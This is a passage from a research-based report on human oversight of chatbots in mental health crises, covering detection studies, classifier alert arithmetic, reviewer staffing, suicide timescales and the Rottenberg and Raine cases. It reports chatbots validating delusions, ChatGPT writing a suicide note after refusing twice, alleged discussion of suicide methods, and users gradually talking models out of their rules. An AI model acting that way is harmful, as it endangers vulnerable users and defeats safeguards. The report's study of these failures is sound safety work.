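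*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article in a medical journal, argues that such risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Users drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks, sometimes while they sleep less and withdraw from other people. Live escalation therefore has no obvious moment to begin, although software could track how a user's conversations change and raise an alert when they steadily worsen. Post-hoc review suits this harm best, as Grow Therapy's correction of its one-sided coach suggests. But correcting the chatbot does not undo a belief that someone already holds. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Someone in his position would need a person to contact them.

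Finally, if someone in danger never mentions it, reviewers can't catch it from the chat alone, no matter when they review it. The person might use the chatbot only for recipes, or hide their plans because they fear what a reviewer would do.

| Harm | Where the evidence is | Pre-approval | Live escalation | Post-hoc review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug advice | The draft reply | Can stop it, if the reviewer spots the error | Likely to miss it unless software also checks replies | Finds it, perhaps after the person has acted |
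| Open statement of intent at night | The latest message | Can improve the reply, but the person has to wait | Best chance of reaching the person | Usually too late |
| Lost job, then a question about bridges | One message, or several days of them | Needs the earlier messages | Needs a classifier that reads the history | Can connect the two, often too late |
| Weeks of agreement with a false belief | The pattern across conversations | Each reply may look acceptable | No obvious moment for an alert | Best chance, if someone then contacts the person |
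| Danger the person never mentions | Outside the chat | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless someone reports the harm |

The table assumes competent reviewers and good software. How far that assumption holds depends mostly on how well models and people detect danger that nobody has stated outright.

### Why weak cues need a history

A reviewer who sees only the latest message may learn little about a user's risk. Suppose that 150 of a service's 100,000 users (0.15%) are at serious risk, and that these users are three times as likely as others to mention sleeping badly. A reviewer who learns only that a user sleeps badly should raise the estimated risk from 0.15% to about 0.45%, which hardly justifies an interruption.

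Suppose the user has mentioned five such things over an evening, all equally telling and independent. The odds then triple five times, rising by a factor of 243, and the estimated risk is about 27%. The true figure would be lower because real cues overlap: people who sleep badly also tend to eat badly and lose concentration. But a reviewer with the whole evening's messages would still have good reason to check on this person.

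Peart and colleagues tested whether chatbots combine cues in this way. They wrote an ordinary conversation in which a user asks for help 21 times with small tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg. They then inserted five remarks suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time, at every fifth turn. Each problem had a mild, a moderate and a severe version, making nine scenarios.

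Three mental health support workers in London helped write the remarks, and two of them decided how strong a good response should be in each scenario. The responses they chose ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the person's safety. They expected almost the same response whether the remarks came together or apart. The researchers then ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026.

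| Model | Met the standard with all five cues in one message | Met the standard with the cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

A model could get a low figure without ignoring the user. When the cues were spread out, GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71% of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. Grok 4.3 did worse, failing to acknowledge any distress in 57% of its final replies. The researchers scored the answers with a Claude model, which might have favoured the other Claude models, though its scores closely matched one researcher's scores for 80 replies.

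They also tested the models without the instructions, memory and safety classifiers that companies add to their products, and with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so ChatGPT's users may get better protection than the GPT-5.5 figures suggest. But if the software that triggers live escalation has the same weakness as these models, reviewers will be alerted to people who describe their distress all at once and miss those who reveal it gradually.

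Peart and colleagues suggest having a model keep a running summary of what the user says about their wellbeing, much like OpenAI's safety summaries. They also warn that a system that records every late night and skipped lunch may interrupt people who are merely busy. Their study did not include conversations in which a series of mild remarks turned out not to indicate a problem.

### Other tests of subtle and explicit cues

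Other studies also found that models respond better to explicit danger. Peart and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes tests of six leading models by the company Mpathic, which had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on suicide risk, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. All six did worse on eating disorders, where users often presented dangerous habits as discipline or fitness. AI companies pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it benefits from finding problems.

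Even a fairly direct disclosure can pass without comment. In Judd, Vaz and colleagues' *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the chance that a model acknowledged risk in its first reply was 85% if the user mentioned past self-injury, but only 27% for past suicidal thoughts. The odds of an acknowledgement rose by about 62% every two turns as users disclosed more. That seems to contradict the results from Peart and colleagues, but these conversations were about the user's distress throughout, whereas theirs also covered pasta and messages to friends.

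In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how a model receives the conversation history. They wrote eight five-message conversations in which a user's suicide risk gradually became acute. In the summer of 2026, they tested each one on the consumer versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and Doubao (Seed2.1). A chatbot succeeded if it recommended suitable real-world help by the point that three experts had set.

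When the models saw only the current message, they succeeded in 10 of 24 cases (41.7%). In an ordinary continuous chat, they succeeded in 12 (50%). When the researchers gathered all the user's messages so far into one fresh prompt and told the models to consider everything, they succeeded in 21 (87.5%). The last two versions contained the same information, so the models evidently did not always make good use of the history in the ordinary chat. The gap was largest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT, but with only eight conversations, these differences between products are uncertain.

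This suggests that an operator could improve oversight with little effort by giving a second model a list of the user's messages, without the chatbot's replies, and asking it to judge them together. The operator could also give the list to a human approver, who would otherwise probably concentrate on the draft. The study can't show which part of the change made the difference, because the fresh prompt also contained the explicit instruction.

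### Long conversations

According to Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safety is harder to maintain over a long conversation than in a single reply. This is partly because users can gradually talk a model out of its rules, for instance by saying they are asking for research. The companies' basic filters look for dangerous words or phrases within a single turn, so they may miss a slow change.

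Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) measured the decline in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They inserted 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, at different points in therapy transcripts, up to 200 turns in. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers scored the judgments with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number between 0 and 1.

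Every family of models got worse as the conversations grew longer, while the clinicians scored 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. But eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians after 200 turns. A good model may therefore be a better detector than a person even after it has declined a little, and it can read every conversation.

The decline also depended on what the conversation contained, not just its length. When the researchers took twelve of the best models up to 1,500 turns, the decline was largest when the preceding text was adversarial. Repeating the model's instructions restored most of its accuracy in therapy conversations but much less in adversarial ones. An operator can easily repeat instructions to a classifier, but it is harder to protect the classifier from a user who has spent three hours persuading the chatbot that talk of death is part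 of a novel.

Nearly all of these studies use invented users or old transcripts. A 2026 review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describes research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots as virtually nonexistent. Nobody outside the chatbot companies knows what share of suicidal teenagers their systems detect.

### Software that judges the chatbot

The tests so far mostly concern danger in what the user says. An operator also needs to know when the chatbot has answered badly, and catching bad answers is the main purpose of pre-approval and of much post-hoc review. Spring Health, a mental health company, has developed an automated test for bad answers called VERA-MH. One language model plays a person with a given level of suicide risk, the chatbot responds, and another model judges the conversation using questions that clinicians wrote.

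In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked that judge's ratings against clinicians' ratings. They generated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Three clinicians rated every conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot detected possible risk and whether it guided the user to human care. The clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and a judge based on GPT-4o reached 0.81 against their majority verdict.

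Despite this close agreement, the AI judges missed some serious failures. The clinicians gave 106 majority ratings of "high potential for harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same rating in 82 of those cases (77%), and GPT-5.2 did so in 90 (85%). An operator that used such a judge to choose which conversations humans read would leave out 15% to 23% of the worst failures. The clinicians also disagreed with each other. When two of them did, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so the same reply might pass or fail depending on which clinician reviewed it.

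Chatbots failed to recognise possible risk in only 1.5% of the clinicians' ratings, but in 53% they failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. This matters for all three timings because the user's answer is often the evidence a reviewer needs. If a chatbot responds to a remark about bridges with sympathy and moves on, a reviewer has to guess what the person meant, even though some people would have said if asked directly.

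Clinicians typically rated the simulated users' way of communicating as "somewhat realistic", and the degree of openness the researchers had asked for came through in just 37% of ratings. The study is therefore weaker evidence about guarded, indirect users than its designers intended. Most of the researchers and all the clinicians who rated the conversations worked for Spring Health.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version in *VERA-MH*, with 100 simulated people and conversations of up to 30 turns. They ran it on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and estimate that testing one company's model costs about $220. At that price an operator could repeat the test after every update, which might have revealed the change in Tessa before Sharon Maxwell did. But the test treats every conversation as separate and excludes any human escalation outside the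 chat, so it can't detect a delusion that grows over a month or show whether an alert would have brought help.

### What an alert is worth

When few people are in danger, most of the flags that software puts on people are false alarms, as with single messages. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 users, 150 are at serious risk in a given week, in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

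The classifier catches 135 of the 150 people in danger and misses 15. It also flags 1% of the 99,850 other users, or about 999 people, so reviewers receive about 1,134 alerts, of which about 12% are real. If the operator raised the threshold so that sensitivity fell to 70% and specificity rose to 99.9%, reviewers would get only about 205 alerts, about half of them real, but the classifier would miss 45 people in danger instead of 15.

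False alarms also build up over time. If each harmless user had an independent 1% chance of a false alert every week, about 41% of them would have at least one within a year. In practice, the classifier would probably keep flagging the same people, such as nurses, crime novelists and the recently bereaved. Fewer users would then be falsely flagged, but reviewers might learn to dismiss alerts about those people, even when one of them really is in danger.

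In the audit of the therapy app Ash, the judge flagged eleven of 600 randomly sampled conversations, including all six that really involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its specificity was 99.2%. Its positive predictive value of 55% is much better than 12%, but its task was easier. About 1% of the Ash conversations contained such talk, and the judge only had to detect it, which is simpler than determining whether a person is at serious risk. At a rate of 0.15%, the same accuracy would produce 841 false alarms for every 150 real cases, so only 15% of alerts would be real.

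Ash's live classifier was less sensitive than the judge. It uses a fast model to flag anything possibly relevant, then a slower language model to check those flags. Stamatis and colleagues don't report its sensitivity, but their figures allow rough estimates. The classifier and the judge both flagged 456 of the 20,000 conversations. If all 456 were real, and the classifier missed only the 80 that psychologists confirmed, it caught about 85% of the cases. If the true share of such conversations was 1%, as in the random sample, there were about 200 in all, and missing 80 means it caught only 60%. Six cases are too few to show which estimate is closer, but an operator shouldn't assume 90% sensitivity without measuring it.

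Raising the judge's threshold did little harm in this case. In September, psychologists had also reviewed 318 conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice in four attempts. None involved someone at risk whom Ash had left without crisis resources. A service whose chatbot offered help less reliably could not reduce its reviewers' workload as safely.

### How well anyone predicts suicide

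Clinicians who meet patients face to face also struggle to tell who is in danger. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact, though many had a known history of self-harm or substance misuse.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the staff were careless. Suppose a service judges 95,000 patients to be at low risk, of whom 95 die, and 5,000 to be at high risk, of whom 25 die. The high-risk patients are five times as likely to die, so the assessments do distinguish between levels of risk. Yet 79% of the deaths are in the low-risk group, because it is so much larger.

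The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, adds in *Chatbot Safety* that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when asked. Given that, he found the Ash results reassuring. The comparison with clinicians slightly favors Ash, because the audit checked only whether it responded to danger that people had expressed, while the clinicians' record also includes people who kept quiet.

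An alert is a sign that someone may need help now, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they are safe. Asking every user about suicidal thoughts would catch a few more people. Peart and colleagues note that accredited mental health services in the United States must screen patients aged 12 and over for suicidal thoughts with a validated set of questions. A clinical chatbot could do the same at enrolment and at intervals afterwards. If a general-purpose chatbot asked every user about suicide before helping with unrelated tasks, it would soon annoy them, and many would click through without thinking.

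### Sophie Rottenberg

The 29-year-old woman who confided only in a chatbot was Sophie Rottenberg, a former health policy analyst who died in early February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* draws on a log of nearly 1,800 pages that her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared with reporters. Her parents did not sue, so no court has examined the case, but the log is much stronger evidence than an allegation.

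She mostly used ChatGPT as an assistant, for recipes, job applications and puppy names. She also gave it a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. She asked it about psychiatric drugs, doses and interactions, and told it that she was having suicidal thoughts. It praised her courage and gave her a long list of advice, which included seeing a professional and calling the 988 crisis line. When she asked it to write a suicide note, it refused twice but wrote one the third time.

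With pre-approval, a competent reviewer would surely have blocked the note and perhaps some of the drug advice, but might well have approved the reply to the user's suicidal thoughts, since it was kind and mentioned both a therapist and a crisis line. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log, thought the reply should have explored why the user didn't want to tell her therapist. A reviewer who only checked for dangerous content wouldn't have noticed this omission.

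Live escalation fits the case best. She stated her suicidal thoughts openly, and her request for a suicide note was a very clear cue. ChatGPT's two refusals suggest that it could detect that cue. But there was no Trusted Contact at the time, and her therapist had no connection with OpenAI. A reviewer would have needed a way to reach her or someone close to her. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention expert, told NPR that she would like a trained human to be able to join such a conversation and ask what was going on.

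Months after Reiley's daughter died, a friend found the log on her laptop. A reviewer reading it while she was alive would have found ample evidence, scattered among recipes and cover letters. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in other people and might be alive. That is plausible, but the log can't prove it, because people who are suicidal often hide it from everyone. OpenAI told NPR that it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses and trained it to recognise indirect signs that emerge over time.

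### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Most of what the public knows about his conversations with ChatGPT comes from the two sides in that lawsuit, and both have an interest in how they portray those conversations.

In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the family alleges that Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. In December he told it that the thought of being able to commit suicide calmed him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT discussed methods with him from January and later discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of his plans. The family also alleges that OpenAI's own systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

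The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* reports that self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so this figure is part of the plaintiffs' case and not an independent finding.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

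These accounts conflict about the cause of his death, but they are compatible on whether software detected the danger. If flags rose tenfold and ChatGPT urged him to get help a hundred times, then software was detecting danger repeatedly. It seems that no person received an alert and acted on it, and a better classifier would not have changed that.

If the allegations are accurate, pre-approval could have stopped the replies about methods, each of which was dangerous by itself. Any of the flags could have triggered live escalation, and their rising number would have been a stronger signal than a single remark in December. A weekly review of accounts could also have caught that rise. The complaint describes months of conversations, so even a fairly slow review might have come in time. But it would have been useless on the last night, when he sent his final messages at around 4:30 a.m.

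The records of the coordinated case contain no finding yet on these claims. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge joined the Raine lawsuit with eleven others on 3 February 2026, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused all twelve until the court system assigned a trial judge. That order dealt only with procedure. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that more suits have followed, including eight that state attorneys general filed in October 2026. Evidence at a trial could establish when OpenAI's software first flagged Adam Raine's messages and whether any employee saw them.

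## Whether a human can respond in time

An employee who read Adam Raine's last messages at 4:30 in the morning might have had only minutes to get someone to him. In an acute crisis, oversight helps only if a human responds faster than the danger develops. Most of what researchers know about how fast it develops comes from people who survived a suicide attempt and described the time before it.

### From the decision to the attempt

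In *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, Simon, Swann and colleagues studied 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston who had survived nearly lethal attempts in the early 1990s. Of these, 24% said they had waited less than five minutes between deciding and acting, including 5% who said one second. Another 47% said an hour or less, according to Means Matter's *When?*, a Harvard summary of the same study, so about seven in ten had acted within an hour.

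The time a human has to respond depends on whether it is counted from the person's first thought of suicide or from their decision to attempt it. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) asked 82 patients of an Austrian psychiatric hospital about their suicide attempts. Of these patients, 48% reported that ten minutes or less passed between the first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt, and 74% reported ten minutes or less between the decision and the attempt.

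Newer studies report somewhat longer times. In *From decision to action* (Paashaus, Forkmann and colleagues, 2021), 36% of the 118 inpatients interviewed had acted within five minutes of deciding, 44% within ten and 73% within three hours. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters* (Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues) found a median of 30 minutes for the whole process among people in India, with the middle half of answers between five minutes and two hours. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, a small interview study from July 2026, 12 of 15 patients described the decision as sudden. One recalled that their doubts had gone quiet without being resolved.

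These figures are rough. In two of the studies, 44% and 74% of those interviewed said they had acted within ten minutes of deciding, and all the studies rely on memory. Most interviews took place within days of the attempt, but Deisenhammer and colleagues note that patients may play down or exaggerate what they did. The interviews also exclude people who died, and Simon and colleagues suspect that their own figure understates how many fatal attempts are sudden. They also acknowledge that someone may have made a plan long before deciding to use it.

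For *The forever decision*, Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. The participants had settled on a method a median of six years earlier, and more than half had made preparations, such as writing a goodbye letter, long before the attempt. Most felt that nobody had taken their suicidal thoughts seriously enough, although 25 of the 27 were receiving psychological care. The group was small and mostly women with long histories of suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show how common such long preparation is. But its findings are compatible with the Houston figures, because someone can prepare for years and still decide in minutes.

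In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues asked people about their thoughts as they happened instead of relying on distant memories. For six weeks, 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts answered short phone surveys, 20,255 in all. Some surveys came hours apart and others every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A person's intent to act helped predict their later intent for only two or three hours, while their desire to die helped predict their later desire for about 20 hours.

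Using only the widely spaced surveys, the researchers would have estimated that periods of severe desire lasted 9.5 hours. The ten-minute surveys lowered the estimate to 1.4 hours. Six people reported high intent only in the ten-minute surveys. A reviewer who checks once a day would probably miss peaks like these, and someone who sounds calm on the phone the next morning may have been in great danger the night before.

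### Which crises each delay can reach

The interview studies give a rough idea of how many people a human could reach before a suicide attempt, assuming that each person sends a message when they decide to make the attempt and that software flags it immediately.

| Time since the decision | Survivors who had not yet acted | Oversight that could respond by then |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | About 95% (Simon and colleagues) | None, only the chatbot's automatic reply |
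| 5 minutes | 64% (Paashaus and colleagues) to 76% (Simon and colleagues) | A clinician watching the conversation |
| 10 minutes | 26% (Deisenhammer and colleagues) to 56% (Paashaus and colleagues) | A clinician watching, or a very short queue of alerts |
| 1 hour | 29% (Simon and colleagues) | Alan's 15-minute checks, or a Trusted Contact review that meets its target |
| 3 hours | 27% (Paashaus and colleagues) | Spring Health's two-hour review |

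The percentages don't fall steadily because they come from different groups of people. They also make the slower methods look better than they are, because someone still has to act after the review. Even so, most of the loss comes early in the wait. Cutting a review from three hours to one might save few of these people, while cutting it from one hour to five minutes might save many.

*Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) concludes from similar studies that intervening between the decision and the act is often impossible. A clinician would have to discover the decision in those few minutes, and most people who later die by suicide have not yet made it when someone assesses their risk. This is a strong argument against expecting much from an occasional appointment, but it applies less to a chatbot, which may be talking with the person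 when they decide. Among the Austrian patients, 77% had contact with someone between the first thought and the attempt, mostly by telephone and seldom with a professional. Sixteen told that person they wished to die. Some people in the same position now presumably write to a chatbot instead.

None of these studies measured the time from the first message that reveals danger to the attempt, which is the interval that matters most to an operator. It could be much longer than the time from the decision to the attempt. About a third of the Houston survivors had told someone they were considering suicide, or left clues, before the attempt. Sophie Rottenberg and, according to his family, Adam Raine wrote about suicide well before they died. A service that responds to the first mention of suicide may have weeks to act, rather than the five minutes it may have if it waits for a statement of immediate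 intent.

Slower review is still useful for people whose danger lasts or returns. An hour or two is enough to reach someone who is thinking about suicide but hasn't decided, and a review the next day can reach someone who is making preparations. A request for help with a goodbye letter deserves attention even if the reviewer sees it late. For harms that develop over weeks, such as a growing delusion or a dangerous diet, a review after five hours is nearly as useful as one after five minutes.

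### What waiting does to a conversation

Pre-approval has to be faster than oversight at other times, because it delays every reply it covers. The closest comparison is text counselling, where people in distress already wait for a human to write back.

Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, studied conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free American service. Counsellors took about a minute and a half to answer each message. The researchers wanted to identify pivotal moments, when the next reply could determine whether the person stayed or abandoned the conversation. At each message from the person in crisis, a language model wrote ten plausible replies. A second model then estimated, for each reply *r*, the probability that the person would eventually leave. The measure is the variance of those ten estimates:

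pivotal score = Var[P(person leaves | conversation so far, *r*)]

The choice of reply matters a great deal if the ten estimates range from 10% to 80%, but hardly at all if they are all close to 40%. Counsellors took an average of 102 seconds to reply at the most pivotal moments and 95 seconds at the least pivotal, although their replies were not longer, which suggests they also sensed that more depended on the answer. The second model predicted the outcome correctly only 73% of the time, so the score is a rough guide, but an operator could still use it to decide which waiting message a human should read first.

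Pivotal moments tended to occur when people were unsure what to do, asked for advice or disclosed something significant. A supervisor would most want to check the chatbot's replies at these moments, which are also when a long silence is probably hardest to bear.

Young people whose mood worsened during a text counselling session were more likely to leave abruptly at Open Up, a service in Hong Kong. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score the mood of each message in 6,207 first-time sessions. The person's mood dipped and then recovered in 63% of sessions, improved steadily in 19% and worsened in 18%. The odds of an abrupt departure were almost ten times as high in the sessions that worsened as in those that dipped and recovered.

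People may leave because they feel worse, so the result doesn't show that leaving made them feel worse, or that delay made them leave. Part of the result would have a simpler explanation if mood usually dips before it recovers, because a session that ends during the dip will look like one that was getting worse. But that would also be a reason to worry about delay, since a person who gives up while waiting may leave when their mood is lowest.

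Users who leave during a wait may not come back. *The Opportunities and Challenges of the First Three Years of Open Up* reports that 65.5% of users contacted the service only once, and that the time lag between texts can make it harder to build rapport. None of this research deliberately varied the delay, so it can't show how many more people would leave if they had to wait an extra minute.

People may also tolerate a longer wait from a crisis line counsellor than from a chatbot, because they expect a person to need time to type. Someone who has been getting chatbot answers in four seconds will notice when the next one takes three minutes, and may guess that they have said something wrong. If they write again in the meantime, the approver may have to start over or send a reply to a message the person no longer cares about.

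### How many reviewers it would take

The speed of a review depends largely on how many reviewers the operator employs. Suppose a service flags one million people a week, a little below the 2025 estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning. If a reviewer spends six minutes on each person, the work takes 100,000 hours a week. If each reviewer reads for 30 hours a week, the operator needs about 3,300 reviewers.

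If a human instead had to approve every reply to those people, with 20 replies per person and one minute per approval, the work would rise to about 333,000 hours a week and the staff to about 11,000. These approvals would cover only people whom software had already flagged, so the reply to the first alarming message might still go out unchecked.

Both figures are too low for a real service. They are based on one million flags, each given the same six minutes. The classifier in the earlier example produced about 1,134 alerts for every 150 people truly in danger. If the one million were people in danger rather than flags, it would produce 7.6 million alerts a week, and reviewing them would take about 25,000 people. Thirty hours a week is also a lot of time to read about suicide. At 20 hours, the original estimates rise to 5,000 reviewers and nearly 17,000 approvers.

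Demand also varies with the time of day. 100,000 hours of work spread evenly over the week keeps about 595 reviewers on duty at any moment. Suppose the busiest hour of the night brings twice the average number of alerts, and the eight-hour night shift as a whole brings one and a half times the average. An operator that staffs the whole shift for its busiest hour needs 1,190 reviewers at night and 446 during the rest of the day, which raises the total from 3,300 employees to about 3,900.

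Night is a bad time to reduce staffing. In the Houston study, 32% of suicide attempts between seven in the evening and seven in the morning came within five minutes of the decision, compared with 15% of daytime attempts. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Simon and colleagues accounted for other factors, such as depression and recent fights. But an operator has to staff for the people who write at night, whatever the reason they act sooner.

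Supporting many languages causes a different problem, because it divides the staff into small groups that can't cover for one another. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or 5.6 employees. Covering fifty languages this way would take 280 people, even if some languages produced only a few alerts a night. Machine translation would help, though it might lose the indirect hints that are already hard to detect.

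Small groups also have longer queues. Suppose that alerts arrive at random and take six minutes on average, with the usual variation between easy and hard cases. For a lone reviewer who is busy a fraction *ρ* of the time, the standard formula for the average wait is

wait = 6 minutes × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

When a single reviewer is busy 50% of the time, an alert waits six minutes on average. At 90%, the average wait is 54 minutes, and about a third of alerts wait more than an hour. If ten reviewers share one queue and are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait falls to about four minutes. A large English-language team can therefore respond quickly while keeping its reviewers busy, but a small team covering a less common language has to either let its reviewers sit idle much of the time or leave people waiting.

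By the same calculation, pre-approval is more feasible than its critics might expect. If each reply takes one minute to review, a group of ten busy approvers would add a wait of about 40 seconds, for a total of 100 seconds per reply, which is roughly the pace of Crisis Text Line. With only one equally busy approver, each reply would take ten minutes, and a person would wait more than three hours in total for 20 replies.

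The largest companies would probably find it harder to recruit enough people than to pay them. At an assumed $40 an hour, the original 100,000 hours would cost about $208 million a year and the approvals about $693 million, or 17 cents and 58 cents for each of 1.2 billion users. But 11,000 approvers would equal more than 40% of the clinicians in Grow Therapy's network, and hiring them from clinics would lengthen the wait for patients there. A small company would also have to pay for night cover from far less revenue.

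### What the chatbot does in the meantime

Even with a fast service, some minutes pass between the alert and a human's response. During that time, the chatbot can keep talking, pause the conversation or show crisis resources.

One advantage of keeping the conversation going is that the person is already talking to the chatbot. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis, found them willing to accept help but very wary of getting it from humans. If the most dangerous period often lasts an hour or two, a conversation that occupies the person for that long may protect them even if it solves nothing. A longer conversation also gives the reviewer more information, especially if the chatbot asks directly whether the person is safe.

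The chatbot may make things worse before a human responds, especially if it has been encouraging a delusion. A pleasant conversation with it may also give the person a reason to ignore the phone when a human calls.

Pausing a chatbot stops harmful replies at once. This suits a chatbot that has given dangerous advice or played a character who approves of the person's death. Grow Therapy pauses its coach when the concern is serious, and it has a therapist to notify. Pausing a general-purpose chatbot may leave the person with nobody to talk to that night.

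A pause can feel like abandonment to someone who has just told a chatbot something they may never have told anyone, and who has no other listener. *When to quit*, a September 2026 study of depression and attempted suicide, describes how waiting gives a person in crisis time to reconsider or be rescued, but can feel harder and harder to bear as the distress continues. Pausing the chatbot makes the person wait without the conversation that was helping them bear it. People also learn from the pause what not to say next time. If an operator must pause the chatbot, it should do so once a human is ready to take over, or at least tell the person what is happening and how long it may take.

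A chatbot can show crisis resources instantly and at no cost, so a person who wants to call doesn't have to wait for a reviewer to agree that they need help. But the call may not be answered. In Nevada, about 11% of callers to the 988 line in 2025 hung up or lost the connection before anyone answered, according to *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*.

Repeating a helpline number can also end the conversation. One participant in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* grew frustrated because the AI mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and they went to sleep without calling. Of all the participants, 16% simply went to sleep after talking to the AI. The researchers count this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That is reasonable, since sleep may get someone through the worst hours, but it could also mean that the person had given up on getting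 help.

*Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, an interview study from August 2026, found that young adults with suicidal thoughts who had used these services disliked replies that felt robotic or generic, even from human counsellors. Holding messages such as "please wait, someone will be with you shortly" are likely to irritate people in the same way. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. This is sensible advice for most people, but it would be badly timed for someone whose conversation is waiting for a reviewer.

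The best default is probably to keep talking within narrower limits. The chatbot would drop any role-play, show the crisis number once and leave it visible, ask whether the person is in immediate danger, and encourage them to put distance between themselves and anything they might use to hurt themselves. It would also say truthfully whether a human is coming and when. If the chatbot is the problem, a separate model with a clean record of the conversation, or a short script written by clinicians, could take over until the human arrives. An operator could compare this approach with pausing the conversation by measuring how many people are still there when a reviewer is ready and how many then accept help.

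Timing matters within this period too. In the invented case, a review that took the full hour would have ended after the person closed the app. If the chatbot had asked at 23:12 for a phone number and the name of someone nearby, the reviewer would still have had a way to reach the person.

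## What happens when a chatbot refers someone to a crisis line

On most general-purpose chatbots, the adult in the invented case would get a sympathetic reply and the number of a crisis line, a service where counsellors talk to people in distress by phone, text or online chat. No reviewer would be watching for this referral. It is a cold referral, because the chatbot gives the number and leaves the person to make contact. In a warm transfer, someone stays with the person until a human helper has taken over, and tells the helper what has happened so far.

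A cold referral helps only if the chatbot offers it, the person acts on it and a counsellor answers. The counsellor then has to find out what is wrong, and someone may need to check on the person later. Some people drop out at each step. We can estimate how many by starting with 100 hypothetical people whose danger the chatbot has recognised.

### Whether the chatbot offers a referral

In October 2026, TIME published *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article on research by Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data to their developers. According to TIME, chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help.

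The research is more reassuring about referrals than that summary. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation came with a list of about ten things a good reply should do. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded nearly all the items and added many of their own. Twenty-five models answered every conversation three times, and a panel of three language models judged the final reply.

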